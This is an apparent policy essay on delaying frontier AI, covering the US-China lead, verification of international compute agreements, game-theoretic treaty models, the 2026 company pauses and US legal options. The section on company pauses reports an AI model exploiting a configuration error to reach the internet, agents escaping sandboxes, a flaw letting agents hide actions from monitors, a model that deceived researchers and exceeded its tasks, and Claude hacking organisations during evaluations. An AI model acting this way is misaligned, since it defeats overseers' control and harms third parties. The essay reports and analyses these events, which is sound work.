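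If the United States halts, the date AI arrives depends on China, so slowing China delays AI for everyone. In Gan's model, halving the growth of China's research capacity adds little more than a month to its catch-up time. But if the United States never resumes, the same change raises the delay to the end of takeoff from 30 months to 56, because most of the remaining progress has to come from China's own research. Halving diffusion adds almost three months to the catch-up time but less than one to the final delay. Measures against distillation are therefore most useful for a short American pause, and limits on chips for a long one.

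### What a larger lead is for

Anthropic wants the United States to close the loopholes on chips and act against distillation. It thinks these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI for repression and military power, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to neglect safety. It also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is well ahead.

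Anthropic's essay argues for a US lead over China, not for delaying AI. In the future Anthropic hopes for, transformative AI arrives in the United States by 2028. A two-year lead would allow a slowdown, as Amodei later argued, but would not cause one. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, although its concerns about repression don't depend on that.

Politicians may never consider the US lead over China large enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the problem is largely psychological. China has trailed in general tests of frontier AI throughout the past year, but Americans still worry that its strengths elsewhere will soon let it win. If Qian is right, a wider gap might only persuade Americans that racing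 works. A government that meant to use its lead to slow down could guard against this by deciding beforehand how many months of the lead it would give up, and at what level of capability.

China might also slow down for its own reasons. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Since then, most of the companies' compliance effort has gone into political and social content, but the same regulators could start regulating AI that carries out cyberattacks. So far, regulators have mainly controlled what companies release. To delay AI worldwide, they would have to restrict what companies build, and Americans would need a way to know they had done so.

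## Whether an international agreement could be verified and enforced

If the United States and China agreed to stop or slow AI development, each would need to check whether the other was complying. Inspectors would have to learn where AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is still doing forbidden research. Locating the chips is the easiest of these tasks, because a large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes it hard to hide.

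AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors in one respect, because computing power is much more dual-use than highly enriched uranium, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out. Highly enriched uranium has few innocent uses, so finding some in the wrong place is strong evidence of cheating. The same chips can answer a hospital's questions or train a forbidden model, so finding them proves little until inspectors know how they have been used.

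### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies in every member country search for existing chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, tips from employees and inspections of suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them. Under Plan A, both countries would put inspectors in those factories and send every chip to licensed data centres.

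An agreement would have to track old chips as well as new ones, even though new chips will soon greatly outnumber old ones. The danger depends on how many chips a secret project has, not on their share of the world's stock.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the untraced 1.5 per cent would be the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run at the MIRI draft's limit in under an hour. Tracing would therefore not stop a secret project from completing a forbidden run, but it would make it hard for the project to advance the frontier, which takes many experiments as well as big training runs.

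*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives a median estimate of about 0.5 per cent for the share of world compute that a competent Chinese project could divert. The co-author still sees a roughly 20 per cent risk that a secret project would overtake the countries keeping the agreement, or come close enough to force them to respond.

The search must also become more accurate as the number of chips grows. To be sure that nobody has hidden 100,000 of 20 million chips, inspectors must account for more than 99.5 per cent of the total. If the total grows a hundredfold, they must account for more than 99.995 per cent.

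Exempting small data centres would save inspectors a lot of work, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this may not be safe even for sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. Methods keep improving, and developers may learn to spread a training run over many sites. Under the MIRI draft, which exempts only clusters of up to 16 H100s, inspectors would have to visit many universities and ordinary businesses as well as AI companies.

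### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can easily tell whether a data centre is switched off. It is much harder to make sure that nobody trains new models in a data centre where people are still allowed to use existing ones. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, but hope that tamper-resistant devices in the chips could later replace some inspections.

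*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes another approach, in which a device called a network tap copies the data passing between chips. A simple computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The company commits to these codes before it knows which records inspectors will check. Inspectors later choose some records at random, and another computer repeats the computations to see whether the results match. This computer is isolated so that the company's secrets never leave it.

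Random checks keep the cost down. If a fraction f of the records conceal forbidden work and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the records conceal forbidden work, inspectors who check 300 have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, however many records there are in total. If only one record in 10,000 does, they need to check about 30,000 for the same chance.

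This calculation assumes that the taps capture everything and that inspectors can recognise forbidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* addresses only the first assumption. Its proposed method would supply raw evidence of what a cluster computed, but inspectors would still have to decide whether the work broke the rules.

Using hardware that is bad at training could make that decision easier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that large training runs need very fast connections between chips, which makes those connections a useful place to check compliance. Plan A also proposes chips with one model's weights built into them. Such a chip could run that model but not train it or run a different one. Countries could keep large numbers of these chips in reserve to use if the agreement collapsed.

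But the owner of inference-only chips could still use them to generate training data or do AI research, and then train a better model elsewhere.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse private information. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and location of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

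IFP reported in August 2026 that none of these technologies was mature and that most of the promising ones had not become working prototypes. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them.

| Method | What it would show | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellite images, electricity use, inspections | Where chips are | Available now |
| Nvidia's Confidential Computing | Some facts about a chip's use, without revealing private data | In existing chips, but not robust enough |
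| Meters for power and other signals | What type of work chips are doing | Immature |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Whether chips did the declared work | Published designs, still immature |
| An AI inspector that reads secrets, gives a short answer and then loses its memory | Whether a company broke a rule | Immature |
| Chips with a built-in model | That the chip cannot train models | Proposal |
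| A fully verifiable data centre | Whether the methods work together at a reasonable cost | Proposal |

A government that wanted to cheat would attack the verification equipment, so laboratory tests would not be enough. IFP proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them without getting caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, including devices on the chips, sensors outside them and information from staff. A government that got past one layer might still be caught by another.

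IFP thinks that without better technology, a reliable international agreement would require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. A slowdown that let companies do only some kinds of work could then become a pause, because nobody could check compliance with anything more complicated than a pause.

### Finding forbidden research

The MIRI draft also bans some research, which leaves much less physical evidence. Scher and colleagues propose detecting it through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. Inspectors at permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. A government could avoid this check by not using its discoveries in those runs until it was ready to break the agreement openly.

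Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it within a year is 98 per cent if 200 people know, but only 18 per cent if ten do. If AI does most of the research, a project may need very few people, and interviews will become less useful too.

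Plan A would instead make nearly all training code and methods public while keeping model weights secret. This would make cheating in known laboratories easier to spot, but it would also help hidden ones. The plan's co-author roughly estimates that outsiders would get 90 per cent of the information relevant to safety decisions, and that a secret project could use about 38 per cent of all progress. If a closed group of auditors released selected information instead, the estimates fall to 40 per cent and 24 per cent.

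Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* identifies another drawback. Under Plan A, companies could publish new methods that an international body then forbade them to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once and quickly pull ahead.

### Punishing a violation

Detection deters cheating only if cheaters expect consequences. Under the MIRI draft, members would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could use diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans to stop it. If those failed, they could take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

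These measures might work against a small country that depends on imported chips. They seem much less likely to work against the United States or China, because sanctions often take years to hurt a large economy and disrupting a project in either country could start a war between nuclear powers. The draft also leaves existing chips in place, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a country that openly broke the agreement might need little time to build superintelligence. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

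Plan A proposes a stranger solution, mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If the agreement collapsed, each country could destroy the other's data centres, or the owner could destroy them while withdrawing. Both would then rely on smaller reserves of compute, roughly preserving the balance from before the agreement.

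The scheme is meant to deal with the compute that would accumulate while Plan A held back software progress. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and about 14 hours in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

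Forethought doubts that governments could respond in time. They would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days or even hours, while the cheating country tried to defend them and copy its best models elsewhere. The scheme also gets more complicated if other countries catch up. If Europe put some data centres near the United States and others near China, neither country could destroy all of Europe's compute without the other's help.

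A more serious problem is that governments might not want to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack because the victim would retaliate, whereas mutually assured compute destruction requires the victim of cheating to attack data centres, knowing that it will lose its own. In Plan A, China has 20 per cent of world compute by 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent, but China holds only 8 per cent of the reserves and the United States holds 80 per cent. If China punished an American violation, it would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

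The destruction would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A government would do this only if it was convinced the alternative was catastrophe. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of both countries' economies before anyone could intervene.

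Forethought leans towards accumulating less compute. Countries would stop building chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If that proved unsafe, they could add chips later, whereas persuading them to destroy existing chips would be very hard. Plan A prefers extra chips, partly because secret projects can steal methods more easily than hardware. More compute would also let companies use safer but less efficient designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read.

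### How long cooperation could last

In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause and monitor each other. Cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. The values he assigns to the possible outcomes are illustrative.

| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other country does not respond in time | 3.2 |
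| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It complies while the other country cheats successfully | 0.6 |

In these figures, survival is worth 1 and control over the resulting AI is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both comply, 20 per cent if one cheats and 40 per cent if both race. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2 and development lowers it by 0.8. If both comply, for example, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, before any deduction for monitoring.

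Let m be the rate at which monitoring detects a secret project, in detections per month. If the other country must discover the project within w months to respond in time, the chance that it does so is 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely discovery, both countries race and get 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. Halving the time available for a response therefore doubles the monitoring required.

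Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than this gain, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

Gan sets w equal to the time a follower, initially six months behind, would need to catch up with the paused leader. This time shrinks during the pause because compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips, even though the leader's visible advantage has not changed.

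| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (detections per month) | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation can last for 25.5 months, because complying becomes safer and therefore more attractive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. That is the limit in this example, because anyone who started cheating later could not catch up before development restarted. Doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start.

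A slow response also limits cooperation, which can last only 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart development after discovering a violation.

These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts for a real treaty. Gan chose the values of the outcomes, the chances of catastrophe and the cost of monitoring, and he says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan also assumes that there are always 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the limit may fall from 18.9 months to 12.4.

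In the model, a temporary lead also counts as decisive. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first after a scheduled restart at month 36. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if the follower could use its lead to gain a lasting advantage.

In another respect the model is too optimistic. The least monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret project in time. That is enough to deter a government that compares average payoffs, but few people would want to depend on it to prevent a catastrophe. A 90 per cent chance of catching a project at the start of the pause would require m to be ln(10)/12, or about 0.19. Monitoring at that level would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. For the gain to exceed the cost, monitoring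 would have to be less than 30 per cent as expensive as Gan assumes.

The threat to restart development may not be credible either. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that discovers cheating would at first do better to keep waiting. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. With these risks and the original monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

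Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, much longer than any of these limits. But Plan A's compute grows more slowly by then, at about 1.6-fold a year compared with fourfold in Gan's example. Its two countries also have equally capable AI, so neither starts with a lead to protect. For equal countries, Gan calculates that cooperation can last for

(1/g) × ln[(e^(12g) − 1) ÷ (e^(wg) − 1)]

months if a secret project needs the equivalent of 12 months' progress to gain a decisive lead. Here g is the monthly growth rate of research capacity and w is now the shortest response time that allows cooperation, 6.89 months. Gan's growth rate of 0.058 gives 12.4 months. Plan A's slower growth, about 0.019, gives 32 months. If monitoring cost half as much, w would fall to 3.45 months and the answer would be 69 months, long enough for the five-year pause. Whether Plan A passes Gan's test therefore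 depends heavily on the cost of monitoring, which nobody knows yet.

Limiting chip production would help more directly. If compute stopped growing, the time needed to catch up and the time available for a response would both stop falling.

### What earlier treaties had to check

The START treaty of 1991 limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took on the Soviet obligations. The parties exchanged data, inspected each other's bases and counted missiles and bombers, many of which satellites could see. No court could enforce the treaty, so each side relied on its own ability to respond to a violation. Gan notes that an American assessment of START considered whether there would be time for countermeasures after one.

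Under START, each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance of power. A small secret AI project that violated a treaty could matter much more if it used its first advances to speed up later ones. Missiles are also easier to classify than chips, because chips have civilian uses such as running hospitals.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a more encouraging precedent for verification research. IFP recommends a programme modelled on Project Vela, in which the US government developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. However, distant sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, whereas a forbidden training run inside an ordinary data centre might look from outside like heavy chatbot use.

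The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries report how much they produce and trade, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. Members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and a fund helps poorer members pay for substitutes.

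An AI treaty could copy some of this. A few companies make nearly all AI chips, and the MIRI draft would likewise offer access to them as a reward for joining. But manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals with others that did the same job, while no substitute offers everything that countries hope to gain from superintelligence. Cheating on the protocol caused damage slowly and gave nobody power over other countries, so members could tolerate discovering it a few years late.

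Even a treaty that inspectors can verify may not last. START and its successor, New START, lasted for decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, a five-year pause would have a 71 per cent chance of surviving intact, and a 30-year halt 12.5 per cent.

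## Whether governments and companies would adopt a delay and keep to it

Companies can adopt a delay fastest because they need nobody's permission to stop their own work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of theirs. Governments could impose a longer delay on every company at once, but by early December neither the United States nor China had done so.

### The company pauses of 2026

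OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached "critical" cyberattack capability, the top level in the company's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

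In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and running them internally, and set teams of AI agents to test its defences. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

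OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

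OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to release in October. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

Anthropic's first pause came after it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, a finding reported in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In a post at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

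On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of development, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment before starting. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

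| Pause | What led to it | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack; signs of critical cyber capability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest run | The same | One planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Restarted 28 August |
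| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests by AI agents | Resumed 1 October, after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Release planned for October | Work on a successor | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude hacked three organisations | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Model releases | After several weeks; exact date unclear |
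| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects and sales | Due to end in January |

Amodei said he could extend Anthropic's latest delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Like the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, the pause keeps a model from the public but doesn't stop the company from using it to develop the next one.

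### Whether any pause slowed the frontier

A pause at one company delays the most advanced AI in the world only if no rival takes the lead in the meantime. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, and Anthropic's pretraining delay is at least 42. Suppose the two companies would otherwise have been level and neither makes up the lost time. OpenAI then reaches each later milestone first, 25 days late, and Anthropic's extra delay does not affect the frontier. If a third company was ten days behind them and never paused, the frontier is delayed by only ten days. The actual delay is harder to calculate, because OpenAI continued some work in August but held back its largest run for more than two weeks.

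Companies would also lose less by pausing because they would make up some of the time afterwards. In Gan's model, if every company paused for six weeks at the start of an 18-month takeoff, the takeoff would end only about two and a half weeks later, because compute would keep growing during the pause.

A delay of two to six weeks is too small to detect in capability scores. The best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the earlier trend at 14 or 15 points a year. At 15 points a year, the score rises about 0.6 points in two weeks and 1.7 in six. The index rises in jumps when companies release new models, so the date of one release can affect the score more than a pause of that length.

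The September score also came too early to show the effects of most of the pauses. GPT-6 Astra, the model that achieved it, came out on 3 September, before OpenAI's second training pause and Anthropic's pretraining delay.

Even a longer series of scores would not show what would have happened without the pauses. If scores rose 16 points a year, the pauses caused a real delay if progress would otherwise have sped up to 20, but had no measurable effect if it would have stayed at 16 anyway.

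OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, suggests that any effect was brief. It appeared less than seven weeks after training resumed and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The public may have waited several weeks longer for a better model, and got one that OpenAI considered better behaved.

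The pauses are therefore better evidence that companies are willing to stop than that stopping delays AI. They show that a leading company will stop valuable work for days or weeks, especially after an embarrassing failure, but nobody has yet tested whether one would stop for a year.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It nevertheless delayed pretraining nine months later.

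The two decisions are compatible, because a company that pauses when it chooses can keep the pause short enough to protect its position, whereas its old rule might have required it to stop until the safeguards were ready. Companies are most likely to change such rules when following them is about to put them at a disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its own safety framework in August, after deciding that Astra might have reached a critical threshold. A rewrite can make rules stricter, but a company that writes its own rules can also loosen them.

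Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary pause either. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead.

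Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is sceptical of Anthropic, offers better evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to proceed. It also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day waiting rule.

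Independent evaluators inside the companies could help, but their access is voluntary too. Readers of the AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings are harmless, then restrict access once an audit threatens its training plans. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of access that a bank can't withdraw.

Investors have not punished Anthropic for its caution so far. Its shares rose on the news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7 per cent, but adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not have been the cause. Investors might also react differently to a longer pause. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei says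 that one American company rarely leads another by more than a few months, and the six-week delay is already a large part of that lead.

A company may also believe that stopping alone would make the world less safe. One of StanislavKrym's readers gives an example in which AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it, and a 60 per cent chance if Anthropic stops and a rival continues. The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right, but if every company thinks it is the safest, each can reason the same way and none will stop.

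### What the US government could do under existing law

The US government could impose a delay on all American companies at the same time, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could make them slow down now with hardly any preparation. One reader replied that no existing law allows this, and examined the two statutes a president would be most likely to try.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. A president could argue that these include computing power and that uncontrollable AI threatens national defence. One objection is that Congress wrote the law to increase factory production, and using it to limit data centres would be a novel reversal of that purpose. The Act also requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before using this power to control its general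 distribution in the civilian market.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act for AI in 2023, but only to collect information. His executive order made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule that took compute away from research would need a much broader reading of the law.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a worse fit. It applies to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, so it gives a president little basis for limiting what American companies do in their own laboratories. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Court may be just as suspicious of an AI slowdown under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive actions of vast economic or political importance.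 However, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on that doctrine.

The reader also estimates that writing a regulation takes 12 to 24 months, because an agency must publish a draft, invite comments, answer them and publish a final version. That is plausible for ordinary regulations, but the Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the general law on rulemaking. The Act normally requires only 30 days for public comment, and in urgent circumstances it allows temporary rules without a comment period. A president determined to use the Act could therefore have a rule in force within months.

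Keeping a delay in force would be harder than adopting one. Any affected company could sue, and a judge could suspend the rule while the case continued. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to protect people who have not sued, but that would make little difference, because only a handful of companies build frontier AI and each could bring its own case. OpenAI and Anthropic might choose not to sue, because they have endorsed pacing, but a single competitor that won an exemption would still put pressure on them to speed up.

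Another reader thinks this analysis gives the law too much weight, because the executive branch has already pressured AI companies without clear authority. Winter and Bullock's account of how the Department of War treated Anthropic supports this point. Threats might well produce a quick pause, but they are a poor basis for a long one, because companies would not know exactly what the government required or for how long, and the next president could drop the policy without repealing anything.

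Congress could avoid much of the legal uncertainty by writing the limit into a new statute, but a president could still decline to enforce it. This happened with the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The bill became law only seven weeks after its introduction, and the Supreme Court upheld it about nine months later, two days before it took effect. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and repeatedly extended the reprieve through 2025.

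### Where governments stand

President Trump opposes slowing AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful".

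His main policy on the subject is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, voluntarily promising to police themselves. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Those steps could make a later slowdown easier to check, but they don't slow the companies down.

Congress has become more likely to act on AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Some members want much stricter limits than Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, does. Representative Greg Casar is promoting a ban on superintelligence with Senator Sanders, according to Common Dreams. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development that "can't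 wait until 2027".

A contested bill would still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and two thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. Democrats would need Republican support for either. Trump's term runs until January 2029, several months after Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder. If that forecast is right and the president doesn't change his mind, a law that slows AI before the Automated Coder arrives would need a veto-proof majority, and probably a way to make him enforce it.

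Supporters of regulation also disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the part on this question. Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. Mowshowitz agrees, at least for frontier AI. States already require some reporting. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Mowshowitz worries that companies will comply with such laws only on paper, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 while keeping its own separate policy.

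Public opinion favours regulation more clearly than it favours delay. Stanton quotes a view that voters in the November midterms showed they were "unhappy about AI", but people who are unhappy about electricity prices or lost jobs may still not want to wait longer for better medicine. The Future of Life Institute asked a more relevant question in a 2025 poll, in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted proof of safety first. But the poll predates the attack on Hugging Face, and the institute campaigns for that position. The institute also didn't ask people what they would give up for a delay, or whether they would accept one if China continued.

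The United States and China are at least talking about AI. Teams from the two countries discussed it during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions as candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

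Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would advance the dialogue there. He listed its aims, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarises as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents. None of these requires either country to slow down. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. It is unclear whether officials held the formal session of the dialogue that the White House had promised.

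China's participation shows that it is interested in preventing accidents, but is weak evidence that it would accept limits on development, which would require it to give up far more than a warning line or a shared testing method would. Because Trump is hostile to international rules, China has also not had to reveal whether it would agree to a slowdown if the United States proposed one.

### Whether a delay could arrive in time

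Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The reader who examined the legal options estimates that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. His examples of quick legislation are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. He says Dodd-Frank took 15 months, but it came 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed.

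The table applies these precedents to a process that starts in January 2027. For the Defense Production Act, it allows three months to draft a rule and one for comments.

| Route | Time needed | When it would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision | Days | January 2027 |
| Rule under the Defense Production Act | 4 months | May 2027, unless a court blocks it |
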